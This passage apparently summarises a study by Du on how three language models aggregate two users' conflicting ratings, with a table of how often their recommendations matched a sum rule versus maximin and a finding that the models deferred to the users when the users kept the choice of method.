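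Du used 600 such conflicts with invented ratings and 600 with real film ratings. When the prompt didn't mention how to combine the ratings, the models recommended a single option in 93 to 98 per cent of cases. When the prompt told them to choose a reasonable method themselves, they always recommended a single option. The table shows how often the recommendation matched the sum. Nearly all the other recommendations matched maximin.

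| Model | No instruction, invented ratings | No instruction, film ratings | Told to choose a method, invented ratings | Told to choose a method, film ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 55.6% | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 26.9% | 52.8% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 60.9% | 81.0% | 86.0% |

In a separate test with 250 of the conflicts, all three models applied both rules without error when Du told them which to use, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the differences. The figures also don't show that each model has a fixed rule of its own, because repeating an identical prompt changed the recommendation in 8 per cent of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10 per cent for Qwen and 20 per cent for Claude.

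The setting had only two users, who gave explicit ratings, and Du treated a 4 from one as equal to a 4 from the other. A model advising both towns would first have to estimate the utilities and put them on a common scale.

In a third version of the prompt, the users kept the choice of method for themselves. The models then recommended an option in only one of 3,600 conflicts. In nearly every other case, they explained which option each method would select and asked the users which method they wanted.
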